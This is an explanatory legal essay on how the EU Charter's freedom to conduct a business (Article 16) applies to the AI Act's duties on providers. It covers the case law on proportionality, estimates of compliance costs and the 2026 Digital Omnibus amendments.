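# The freedom to conduct a business (Article 16 of the EU Charter) in AI regulation

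## What does the freedom to conduct a business protect, and which AI Act duties restrict it?

Article 16 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) protects the freedom to conduct a business. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. Companies invoke Article 16 against EU laws and orders that cost them money or limit what they can sell. They could also invoke it against the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which places duties on companies that develop artificial intelligence for the European market.

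Article 16 of the *Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) is a single sentence. It states that the freedom to conduct a business "is recognised", but only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". The neighbouring articles on expression, work and property all open with "Everyone has the right". Article 16 does not say who holds the freedom, and its wording is weaker. The closest parallel among the Charter's freedoms is conscientious objection in Article 10(2), which is also "recognised" subject to national laws.

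The EU courts test laws against Article 16, but they treat its cautious wording as a reason to allow public authorities a wide range of restrictions. If the condition were taken literally, Article 16 would protect only what the law already allows, and a company could not use it to challenge a law such as the AI Act.

The Charter's drafters attached a set of official Explanations, which lack the force of law but which courts must take into account. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), in *Article 16*, reproduces the relevant passage. It divides the freedom into three parts:

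- **Economic activity.** This is the freedom to carry on a trade or commercial activity, which the Explanations trace to two judgments of the 1970s, *Nold* and *Eridania*. In later case law it includes a business's right to use its economic, technical and financial resources as it chooses, within the limits of its liability for its own acts.
- **Freedom of contract.** A business may choose whom to deal with and on what terms. The words appear only in the Explanations and not in Article 16, as Transformative Private Law, an academic blog, points out. It quotes Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (an adviser to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court), who thought that freedom of contract had not yet found its proper place in EU law.
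- **Free competition.** Here the Explanations cite no judgment at all, only Article 119 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which commits the EU to an open market economy.

The freedom to conduct a business was a late addition to the Charter. In 1999 the EU's heads of government set up a Convention of 62 members to write down rights that Europeans already had. The Convention's first list, in January 2000, included a right to choose an occupation but nothing about running a business. That July, nine members from the centre-right European People's Party proposed a separate article on freedom of enterprise, and the first full draft of the Charter recognised the freedom to conduct a business without any condition. Jürgen Meyer, who represented the German parliament, wanted the article deleted or balanced by a right to strike. The Convention added the condition about EU and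 national law on 26 September, the day it finished the text, to reassure members who feared an unlimited right. The EU proclaimed the Charter in December 2000, and the Lisbon Treaty made it binding in 2009.

### Should companies hold this right?

Scholars still disagree about whether the Convention summarised older case law in Article 16 or created a new and disruptive provision with a neoliberal purpose. O'Connor (2024) enters this debate in *Business Freedoms and Fundamental Rights in European Union Law*. The older cases gave businesses modest protection. In *Nold*, for example, the Court of Justice refused to protect "mere commercial interests or opportunities", because uncertainty is part of doing business.

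Gill-Pedro (2022), in *Whose Freedom is it Anyway?*, objects to this freedom on the grounds of who benefits from it. The argument starts from the premise that freedom, as a founding value of the EU, belongs to human beings. A company is a means to human ends, so it deserves rights only where they protect people, as a newspaper's freedom to publish protects journalists and a church's freedom to operate protects its worshippers. Gill-Pedro then asks whose liberty is at stake when a company resists regulation. Shareholders hold contractual claims but do not control the company. Directors control it, but they must act in its interests rather than their own. Employees may even lose freedom. In *Achbita*, a Belgian case, the security company G4S dismissed a receptionist who wished to wear an Islamic headscarf, and the Court of Justice counted the company's wish to appear neutral to customers as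 part of its freedom under Article 16.

Gill-Pedro allows one exception. When a state uses its economic powers arbitrarily against a company, as Russia did against the oil company Yukos, everyone's political freedom suffers, so protecting the company also protects the public. The same reasoning would apply to a regulator that singled out one AI developer for reasons unrelated to its products, but not to a general law that all developers must follow.

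Defenders of the right answer in two ways. FRA presents it as a way to let individual aspirations flourish and to encourage innovation. Usai, in *The Freedom to Conduct a Business in the EU*, values it for a collective benefit, because it may promote economic, social and political integration. Usai's argument does not really answer Gill-Pedro's objection, since a right can be good for integration without making any person freer. FRA's argument does better, at least for small firms. If two founders own and run a start-up, a ban on its only product ends a project they chose. Gill-Pedro would reply that as directors they act for the company. That is correct under company law, but the founders have still lost something of their own. The argument is much less persuasive for a multinational. O'Connor takes a middle position and wants courts to read Article 16 together with the Charter's social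 rights and the relevant legislation, rather than as a free-standing economic liberty.

Courts treat companies as holders of the right. When Amazon relied on Article 16 in a case it brought in 2023, the judges first rejected several procedural objections, none of them about whether a company can hold the right, and then examined the claim on its merits. The academic dispute now matters mainly for how much weight the right should have. Gill-Pedro wants courts to take the condition in the text seriously, so that the article would not protect a company's freedom to do what EU or national law forbids. On that reading, the AI Act would help define the freedom, and there would be little restriction to justify.

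### When a duty counts as an interference

An interference is a measure that restricts a Charter right, and it is unlawful only if the authority responsible cannot justify it. The fullest recent account of what counts as an interference under Article 16 comes from Amazon's case. The European Commission had designated Amazon's online store under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA's heaviest duties fall on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Amazon asked the General Court (2025), which hears such challenges first, to annul the designation.

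The judges used a definition that the Court of Justice had framed for an order to block a website, in a judgment reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-314/12, UPC Telekabel Wien*. A duty interferes with the freedom to conduct a business if it limits how a company uses its resources by requiring measures that may:

- represent a significant cost,
- considerably affect how the company organises its activities, or
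- call for difficult and complex technical solutions.

Any one of these is enough, and the word "may" keeps the threshold low. The General Court listed the DSA's requirements for the largest platforms, including risk assessments, an independent audit at the platform's own expense, an internal compliance function and public reports. It concluded from the list alone that there was an interference, so Amazon did not have to prove what the requirements cost. Amazon lost at the next stage and has since appealed, as Tar (2026) reported in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. The Commission has also appealed, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). It argues that the judges should not have let Amazon attack certain provisions of the DSA through a challenge to the company's designation.

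Once a company has shown an interference, Article 52(1) of the Charter supplies the test for justifying it. The wording, which FRA's *Article 52* sets out, works as a checklist of four conditions:

1. **The law must provide for the restriction.** A duty written into the AI Act meets this condition easily, because the Act is legislation. A demand that an official makes without a legal basis would fail it.
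2. **The restriction must respect the essence of the right.** The essence is the core that no restriction may touch. Amazon did not claim that the DSA went this far, and the judges observed that the company could still run a marketplace.
3. **It must genuinely serve a recognised aim.** The aim may be an objective of general interest or the protection of other people's rights. The AI Act's stated aims include a working internal market and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.
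4. **It must be proportionate.** The restriction has to suit its aim, be necessary for it, and not be excessive in relation to it.

Companies often plead the right to property, in Article 17, alongside Article 16. Article 17 protects established legal positions that have an asset value, whereas Article 16 protects the running of the business. The General Court held that administrative burdens do not interfere with the right to property, and noted that Amazon would still own its platform after complying with every duty in the DSA.

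### The AI Act and the duties of providers

In *AI Act*, the European Commission calls the Act the first-ever legal framework on AI. Most of the Act's duties fall on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market under their own name. How much a provider must do depends on what it sells.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some practices outright, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. According to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the research project ALFIE, a 2026 amendment extended the restrictions to non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. High-risk AI systems may be sold, but only under strict conditions. They include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of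 certain products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. The most capable of these carry what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that their failures or misuse could harm the EU market or the public on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. An amendment postponed some of the Act's duties, and the Act will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the postponement as little more than buying time.

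A company can easily show that these rules interfere with Article 16, because many of them closely resemble the DSA duties in Amazon's case. The part of the freedom that each rule affects shapes the complaint a provider can make.

The AI Act's prohibitions restrict economic activity most directly, because a company may not sell the product at all. The other duties allow the product to be sold but change how the provider must work.

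**Risk management.** Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and repeat this process throughout the system's life. Article 17 also requires a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing and data handling. These duties restrict economic activity because they determine how a company assigns its engineers and when it can call a product finished. They correspond to the second item in the courts' definition, the effect on organisation.

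**Documentation.** Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must draw up a technical file that lets the authorities check whether the system complies, and must keep the file for ten years. This mainly adds costs. Providers of general-purpose models must keep documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and must also give information to companies that build products on their models. Suppliers and customers normally negotiate what information they share, so this second duty affects freedom of contract. Providers of free and open-source general-purpose models are exempt from both duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

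A **conformity assessment** is a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and the provider must complete it before the system goes on sale. For most uses on the Act's list, the provider carries out the check itself. Some biometric systems and many of the regulated products need a notified body, which is an independent organisation approved by a member state. The duty restricts economic activity by delaying entry to the market. Where a notified body is compulsory, the duty also affects freedom of contract, because the provider must hire an outside firm it might never have chosen to deal with. A provider could also argue that the duty harms competition, since a fixed cost burdens a small entrant more than an established rival. The 2026 amendment weakens that argument somewhat by simplifying obligations for smaller organisations.

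**Model evaluation.** Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must test their models by standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties also restrict economic activity, and they are the Act's clearest example of duties that need complex technical solutions.

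**Copyright policy.** Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must detect and respect the reservations by which authors and publishers refuse to let others mine their works for data. This limits the material the provider can use. It also affects freedom of contract, since the provider must either obtain a licence for a reserved work or leave it out. The need for a licence comes from copyright law, though, so a provider that objects to it is objecting more to the Copyright Directive of 2019 than to the AI Act. The Act adds geographic reach, since according to recital 106 in its preamble, providers that sell in the EU should follow the policy wherever they train their models.

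**Training-data summary.** Article 53(1)(d) requires the same providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. Writing it takes time and money, but the more serious objection is that competitors can read it too. Amazon similarly argued that the DSA's public register of advertisements would expose its advertisers' strategies and make its store less attractive than platforms not subject to the strictest rules. The General Court rejected the argument because Amazon had produced no evidence that the register would deter advertisers.

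## How do the EU courts decide whether a restriction goes too far?

A company can usually show an interference with Article 16 easily, so most cases depend on proportionality, the last condition in the Article 52(1) checklist. The courts have applied it strictly in some cases and leniently in others. In 2011 an internet provider relied partly on Article 16 to defeat a court order. Sky relied on it against an EU directive in 2013 and lost, as did Amazon against the DSA in 2025.

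### Scarlet Extended: an order to filter everything

SABAM manages the copyrights of composers and authors in Belgium. In 2004 it concluded that customers of Scarlet, an internet access provider, were downloading its music without paying, using software that lets users share files directly with one another. SABAM sued Scarlet as the company best placed to stop them. An expert appointed by a Brussels court advised only that filtering could not be ruled out entirely, despite numerous technical obstacles. In 2007 the court ordered Scarlet to make unlicensed sharing of SABAM's music impossible or pay periodic fines. Scarlet appealed, and the appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed such an order.

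According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Scarlet Extended SA v SABAM* (2011), Scarlet would have had to pick out the file-sharing traffic from all its customers' communications, find the files containing protected works, decide which of them its customers were sharing unlawfully, and block those.

The order failed on two grounds. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 forbids member states to impose a general duty on internet providers to monitor the information they transmit. The filter would have required Scarlet to inspect everything it transmitted, so the order broke that ban regardless of its cost.

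The other ground was the Charter. Copyright is a fundamental right under Article 17(2), but it is not absolute. When Charter rights conflict, national courts must strike a fair balance between them. This order had no time limit and covered all future infringements, including infringements of works not yet created. Scarlet would have had to install "a complicated, costly, permanent computer system at its own expense". The Court called this a serious infringement of the company's freedom to conduct its business.

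The judges also considered the rights of Scarlet's customers. The filter would have collected IP addresses, which are personal data because they identify users. It might also have blocked lawful files, since exceptions to copyright differ between member states and some works are free for anyone to share. The judges therefore weighed copyright against both the customers' interests and Scarlet's.

In *Filtering for Copyright Enforcement in Europe after the Sabam cases*, Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2012) find the result reasonable but criticise how the Court reached it. They think the Court's finding that the filter amounted to general monitoring was already enough to decide the case against SABAM. When the judges turned to fundamental rights, they relied mainly on the freedom to conduct a business and gave the customers' data protection and freedom of information one paragraph each. The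 judges did not discuss the right to private life or the secrecy of communications, although the filter would have inspected customers' traffic. They also did not explain why Scarlet could not lawfully process the IP addresses.

Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius also warn that business freedom will weigh less as filters become cheaper or easier to install. This is a good objection, because a cheap filter scans as much private correspondence as an expensive one. It also limits what companies can take from *Scarlet*, the best-known victory for Article 16. The company in that case also had a statutory ban and its customers' rights on its side, and part of its argument depended on the price of the technology.

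### UPC Telekabel: the provider chooses the means

In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled on a narrower order against the Austrian internet provider UPC Telekabel. Rightholders wanted UPC to block a website that offered protected works without permission. UPC objected that it had no contract with the site's operators and that nobody had shown its customers used the site. According to Mondaq's *ECJ says internet service providers can be ordered to block copyright infringing*, the Commercial Court of Vienna told UPC to block the site's domain name and known IP addresses. A higher court then ruled that UPC should be free to choose its own method.

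The Advocate General thought this freedom made the order worse. An order that names only the result leaves the provider to guess how much is enough. The provider risks a fine if it does too little and violates its customers' rights if it does too much. A case note, *UPC Telekabel Wien, Case C-314/12, Court of Justice of the European Union* (2014), calls this the "ISP's dilemma" and describes it as surprising that the Court was not more troubled by it.

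In *UPC Telekabel v Constantin Film* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the open wording of the blocking order as an advantage. UPC could choose the measures that best suited its resources and abilities, and it could avoid a penalty by proving that it had taken all reasonable steps. The order therefore left the "very substance" of the freedom intact, according to the Court's 2014 press release. To protect the other parties, the Court required that UPC's measures not needlessly cut users off from lawful information and that they at least seriously discourage visits to the site.

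The order against UPC differed from the one in *Scarlet* in scope as well as in the choice of means. UPC had to block one website, whereas Scarlet would have had to examine all its traffic indefinitely. The Advocate General's worry also remains fair, because a flexible duty costs less to carry out but leaves the company with the risk of misjudging what the law requires.

### Sky Österreich: the test step by step

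*Scarlet* and *UPC Telekabel* concerned orders against single companies. In *Sky Österreich*, the Court of Justice had to decide whether a piece of EU legislation was valid.

In August 2009 Sky bought the exclusive right to broadcast Europa League football in Austria for three seasons. Sky said the licence and production cost it several million euros a year. The following month it agreed to let the broadcaster ORF make short news reports from the matches for EUR 700 per minute, under an agreement that would end when Austrian law changed on 1 October 2010. After that date, an EU directive on audiovisual media entitled any broadcaster to use short extracts from such events, and capped the payment at the extra costs of giving access to the signal. The Austrian regulator found that Sky had no extra costs, so ORF owed nothing.

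A ninety-second extract, the longest the directive envisaged, would have cost ORF EUR 1,050 at the agreed rate. The Austrian body hearing the appeal asked the Court of Justice whether the cap was compatible with the Charter. It pointed out that the German and Austrian constitutional courts had considered a free right to make news reports disproportionate.

In *Sky Osterreich v ORF* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied every stage of the Article 16 test (paragraphs 41 to 67). The directive at issue interfered with Sky's freedom of contract because Sky could no longer choose which broadcasters received news extracts or set the price for them.

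The Court then explained that the freedom is not absolute and "must be viewed in relation to its social function". The judges did not define this phrase, but it seems to mean that a business affects other people's interests, so the law may shape how it operates for the public's benefit. They concluded from this idea and the cautious wording of Article 16 that public authorities may intervene in a broad range of ways. This also affects how courts apply the proportionality requirement.

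The restriction did not affect the essence of the freedom, because Sky could still charge for showing the matches and sell the rights to others. On proportionality, the Court began with the strict rule that if several measures would work, the legislature must choose "the least onerous".

The directive pursued the legitimate aim of protecting the freedom to receive information and the pluralism of the media, which Article 11 of the Charter guarantees. Broadcasters were increasingly buying exclusive rights to major events, which could keep the public from learning about them. The directive was suited to its aim because it gave every broadcaster access to these events, regardless of its wealth.

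Necessity was harder to establish, because the Court accepted that a milder rule existed, under which broadcasters would contribute to what Sky had paid for the rights. The Court rejected this rule as less effective. Depending on how the payment was calculated, a higher price could deter or prevent some broadcasters from asking for extracts, and the public would then see less. This reasoning is plausible for a fee linked to the price of football rights, but less convincing for a small fixed fee, because ORF had agreed to pay EUR 700 per minute. The Court did not consider a fixed fee separately.

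Last, the Court considered whether the directive struck a fair balance between Sky's freedom and the public's right to information. It relied on the directive's limits. Broadcasters could use the extracts only in general news programmes, not in entertainment, where they would be worth much more. They also had to name the source, which gave Sky some publicity. And a company buying exclusive rights in future could offer less for them because it would have to share extracts. The legislature was therefore entitled to put public access to information ahead of freedom of contract.

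The annotation *The freedom to conduct a business and the right to receive information* notes how far the outcome departs from German and Austrian constitutional case law. National courts can evidently take the same economic interest more seriously than the Court of Justice does.

### Amazon v Commission: lenient review

In *Amazon*, the General Court gave the legislature even more discretion. It found that the DSA's duties interfered with Article 16. Amazon argued that this interference was disproportionate because online marketplaces did not cause the risks that the DSA was meant to reduce, milder rules would have been enough, and the costs were too high.

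The General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) sets out the standard of review. The EU legislature has broad discretion when it makes political, economic and social choices and must carry out complex assessments. In such areas, a court may strike down a measure only if the measure is "manifestly inappropriate" for its objective. The judges added that consumer protection can justify even substantial economic losses for some companies.

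Amazon argued that marketplaces could not pose "systemic" risks because, unlike banks, they do not form an interconnected system. The judges replied that the Digital Services Act addresses risks to society as a whole, which depend on how many people a platform reaches. They added that Amazon had banned political, misleading and discriminatory advertisements, which suggested that advertisers might try to place them. They concluded that the legislature had made no manifest error in covering large marketplaces.

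Under paragraph 79 of the judgment, a measure does not breach Article 16 merely because the legislature could have chosen a less restrictive one. The judges still considered the alternatives and found each of them less effective. Excluding marketplaces would have left the risks they pose unaddressed. Assessing each platform individually, rather than by its number of users, would have made designation slower and more expensive. Limiting access to the advertising register to researchers and authorities, as Amazon wanted, would have prevented consumer groups and the media from using it to spot harmful advertisements.

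Amazon argued that the Commission had underestimated the costs of the DSA when it proposed the law. In paragraph 93 the judges answered that the legislature does not always need an impact assessment and is not bound by one. Even if the Commission's economic assumptions were too optimistic, that alone would not make the law disproportionate. A company therefore gains little by finding mistakes in the Commission's figures unless it can also show that the law is plainly excessive.

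Amazon and a German trade association that supported it said they would have to make complex changes to their computer systems. Neither estimated what the changes would cost, even though Amazon had submitted an economic study. The judges noted this omission in paragraph 120 but did not base their conclusion on it alone. They said the importance of protecting consumers could still justify large costs. A proper estimate would therefore have helped Amazon, but it probably would not have changed the outcome.

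Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, sees the same approach in EU financial law. Authorities act before harm occurs and put heavier duties on the largest institutions, and courts defer to them because the predictions are technical and uncertain. The comparison explains why Amazon struggled. Preventive laws deal with harm that may never happen, so a company can rarely prove that the legislature was plainly wrong to fear it.

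### The appeals

Amazon (case C-40/26 P) and the Commission (case C-47/26 P) have both appealed to the Court of Justice. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reported no ruling on either appeal as of 18 October 2026. The online retailer Zalando, which lost a similar challenge in September 2025, also has an appeal pending.

The Commission won the case but objects to the way Amazon was allowed to argue it. Amazon used a plea of illegality, meaning it challenged its designation by arguing that the law behind it was invalid. The Commission told the General Court that the designation merely applied the DSA's user threshold and had no direct legal connection with the duties that follow from it. The judges disagreed, because the provision that sets the threshold also subjects large platforms to those duties. If that provision were invalid, the designation would be too.

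If the Commission wins on this point, a platform may be unable to challenge a particular duty until the Commission enforces that duty against it. The Court of Justice might then not need to rule on Article 16 in this case.

Appeals are limited to points of law, according to the press release *Amazon’s action against the Commission's decision designating the platform Amazon Store* (2025). Amazon can therefore argue that the General Court used too lenient a standard, but it cannot support its case with a new cost estimate. While the case was running, Amazon won an interim ruling that delayed its duty to publish information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned that ruling in March 2024.

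### Does paragraph 79 contradict Sky?

The two judgments conflict if read literally. Under *Sky*, the legislature must choose the least onerous of several suitable measures, but under *Amazon*, a law can stand even if a less restrictive measure was available.

One way to reconcile them is to separate the rule from the way courts enforce it. The legislature must choose the least onerous measure that works, but judges step in only when its choice is plainly wrong. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Sky*. It held that the legislature "could legitimately consider" higher payments less effective, without itself finding that they would deter broadcasters. On this reading, paragraph 79 means that a company must name a milder measure and show that it would plainly work as well.

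The wording of paragraph 79 goes further than that, however. Suppose everyone agreed that two audit rules would reduce risk equally well, and that one cost half as much. A law imposing the more expensive rule should fail under *Sky*, but it could survive under paragraph 79, because a rule that achieves its objective is not "manifestly inappropriate" for achieving it. The requirement of necessity would then have almost no effect.

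The General Court did not need to go so far. It found that none of Amazon's alternatives would have been as effective, so Amazon would also have lost under *Sky*. The narrower reading is therefore better, since the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice, the higher court, decided *Sky*. Amazon's appeal gives the Court of Justice a chance to settle the point.

### Is Article 16 stronger against individual orders?

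The results so far suggest that companies can challenge a court order more easily than legislation. Scarlet defeated an order, while Sky and Amazon failed to defeat legislation. Courts have good reason to treat the two differently. A legislature has to choose between competing policies for a whole market, and judges are reluctant to replace its choice with their own. A court that issues an order against one company makes a smaller decision and can examine what the order will cost that company.

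This pattern is weaker than it appears, because UPC also faced an individual order and lost. Scarlet won, but it could also rely on the ban on general monitoring and on a second directive, which forbids unnecessarily complicated or costly measures to enforce copyright. Amazon formally challenged an individual decision, but the court applied the lenient standard because Amazon's real target was the legislation behind that decision.

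*Alemo-Herron* (C-426/11), which the Court of Justice decided six months after *Sky*, shows that a company can also use Article 16 against a general rule. A London council transferred its leisure services to a private company, which later sold the business to Parkwood Leisure. The employees' contracts entitled them to the pay agreed by a local government bargaining body. As a private company, Parkwood could not take part in that body's negotiations, and it refused to pay the increases agreed after the transfer. An EU directive protects employees when a business changes hands and allows member states to protect them further.

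The Court held that member states could not use this permission to bind an employer to later agreements it had no chance to negotiate. Such a rule would reduce the employer's freedom of contract so severely that it could damage the essence of the freedom to conduct a business. The Court did not weigh the employees' interests under the usual proportionality test.

Parkwood won, but the Court left the directive in force and interpreted it so that member states could not impose the rule. It had done much the same in *Scarlet*, where it read several directives together as forbidding the filter. In both cases, Article 16 limited what national authorities could do under EU legislation but did not invalidate the legislation. This distinction between national measures and EU legislation describes the case law better than one between orders and general rules.

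The courts also seem to consider how much room a company has to adapt. Parkwood had no say in the pay it would owe, and Scarlet could not limit the scope or duration of its filter. But UPC could choose how to comply, and a broadcaster in Sky's position could offer less for its next contract. An AI developer challenging a regulator's demand would therefore do well to show both that the demand is expensive and that it leaves the developer no workable choice.

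## Are the AI Act's compliance burdens disproportionate?

The European Commission acknowledged in the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal that the AI Act would place "some restrictions" on the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16). It justified them on grounds of health, safety, consumer protection and other fundamental rights, and called them "proportionate and limited to the minimum necessary".

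To support that claim, the memorandum compares policy options ranging from a voluntary labelling scheme to mandatory requirements for every AI system regardless of risk. The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. This record would help the EU in court, because judges who examine necessity look for milder alternatives. However, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave the AI Act's assessment a negative opinion in December 2020 and approved a revised version in March 2021.

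The memorandum is not part of the law. The closest passage in the adopted Act is recital 48, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Recital 48*. The recital names more than a dozen Charter rights, including consumer protection and intellectual property, but not the freedom to conduct a business. It lists rights that an AI system can harm, in order to explain when a system counts as high-risk. Article 16 matters here mainly as a right that the Act itself restricts, so we can infer little from its absence about whether the legislature weighed it.

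More seriously, the 2021 impact assessment did not test the duties that now apply to large language models, because the Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one later, as the European Parliament recounts. This gap is of limited help to companies, since the General Court held in *Amazon* that the legislature does not always need an impact assessment.

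### What compliance costs

The European Commission's 2021 memorandum estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) forecast a total of €100 million to €500 million for the whole market by 2025. The Commission expected between 5% and 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

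The Commission drew on a supporting study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The researchers broke each requirement into tasks, estimated how long each task would take and multiplied that time by the cost of labour. For a company that had not already done any of these tasks, they estimated a cost of about €29,000 per system, or 17% of the system's price. The Commission's figure was much lower because it assumed that many developers already did part of this work. The memorandum describes the requirements as "already state-of-the-art for many diligent operators".

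In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to a Washington foundation partly funded by technology companies, published a far higher estimate. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost a fifth. It also estimated that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system.

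The CEPS researchers replied that the Center had misused their work. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. If a tenth of AI spending goes to high-risk systems, the first limit alone reduces the €31 billion estimate to about €3 billion. They also said that most of the €400,000 came from setting up a quality management system, which many companies already have. But start-ups are the companies most likely to lack one, and the CEPS study put the cost of a new system at €193,000 or more.

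All of these were forecasts about a draft of the Act. The Commission's total was for 2025, when the high-risk duties did not yet apply, so nobody could check it against companies' actual spending.

More recent figures from the Commission's effort to simplify the Act are estimates of savings rather than costs. According to the trade publication eeNews Europe, the Commission expected simpler documentation to save smaller companies €225 million a year. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but this covers a whole package of digital laws.

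If the €225 million is right, paperwork for smaller companies alone would have cost at least that much each year. That is large compared with the €100 million to €500 million the Commission once forecast in total, although the two estimates cover different companies and periods. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) also questions the new figures, calling the savings estimates for the package "overly simplistic and one-sided" and saying that other, negative effects could outweigh the savings.

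A provider would therefore do better to bring its own accounts to court than to rely on any of these totals. An average also does not show how heavy the burden is for the company most affected.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The amending law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

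The Digital Omnibus mainly delays the Act's obligations. High-risk systems in the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, and expands the AI Office's enforcement role. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", which are larger but employ fewer than 750 people.

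The legislature postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

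Without the delay, providers would have had a good argument under Article 16, because they would have faced heavy duties and possible fines before the standards explaining how to comply existed. Providers of general-purpose models can still make a similar complaint. Their duties have applied since August 2025, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them. It recommends a code of practice instead, but following the code does not create the presumption of conformity that following harmonised standards would.

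Raposo considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems will still be too demanding once the new dates arrive. The Jacques Delors Centre, by contrast, warned before adoption that the package could weaken safeguards for fundamental rights without a proper assessment of the effects, which would leave it open to legal challenge. The amended Act could therefore be challenged in court as too strict or too lenient.

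### Is the Act too rigid?

In *The freedom to conduct a business as a driver for AI governance*, Neves (2023) makes the most detailed argument for companies. Neves argues that Article 16 is not a lesser right, because the Charter does not rank rights and a right is not inferior just because it often gives way. In Neves's view, the words "in accordance with Union law" cannot let the legislature restrict the freedom as it likes, since an ordinary law would then outrank the Charter. Neves quotes Advocate General Szpunar, who wrote in 2021 that the freedom's social function does not make it a "second-class" right.

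The argument for equal rank is convincing, because if Article 16 protected only what legislation already allows, the Court of Justice would have had no reason to test the directive in *Sky* against it. But equal rank does not determine how strictly judges should review a law, and on that point *Sky* and *Amazon* favour the legislature. Neves accepts that the legislature needs wide discretion when regulating risk.

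Neves would keep the Act and considers most of its requirements proportionate, but objects to deciding in advance, by category, what each system must do. Risk depends on circumstances, so a fixed category will sometimes include a harmless system or impose a duty that does more harm than good. Neves gives the example of a stop button, which would let a person halt a system even where human intervention makes an accident more likely.

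Neves proposes an "escape valve" as a remedy. A provider could show the authorities that a particular duty is disproportionate in its case because the system brings benefits that society shares and does not violate fundamental rights. Neves borrows this idea from EU competition law, which permits some restrictive agreements between companies if consumers receive a fair share of the gains.

Neves criticised the draft, and the final Act addresses some of the criticism. The draft required training data to be complete and free of errors, which Neves thought might be impossible. The adopted Article 10 requires this only "to the best extent possible". Article 14 now requires human oversight measures, including the stop button, "as appropriate and proportionate".

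Article 6(3) also exempts a system in one of the listed uses from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* (Pavlidis, 2026), this exemption covers systems with a limited role, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing material for a human assessment. It never covers systems that profile people. The provider itself assesses whether its system qualifies and must document that assessment (Gill-Pedro, 2025, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*).

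This gives providers some relief, but less than Neves wanted. A provider can use it to argue that its system is not risky, but not to contest a particular duty when the system is risky.

The Act also adjusts some burdens to company size. Small firms may use a simplified form for technical documentation, pay lower fees for conformity assessments and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under an authority's supervision. Quality management must be proportionate to the size of the organisation. The maximum fine for most offences is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, but for small firms it is the lower of the two.

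The AI Act's measures for small companies make it harder to call the Act disproportionate as a whole, because the legislature can show that it considered the companies least able to afford compliance. But a five-person company that builds a hiring tool must still manage risks, check its data and keep records. A complete exemption for small firms would be hard to defend, because such a company's system can harm as many applicants as a large company's.

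Pavlidis describes how the AI Act's compliance duties protect other people's rights. Providers must examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights, and design systems so that the organisations using them can understand the output. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the part AI played in it. Without such duties, a rejected job applicant has little chance of discovering discrimination, because the evidence is inside the provider's system and the employer's files.

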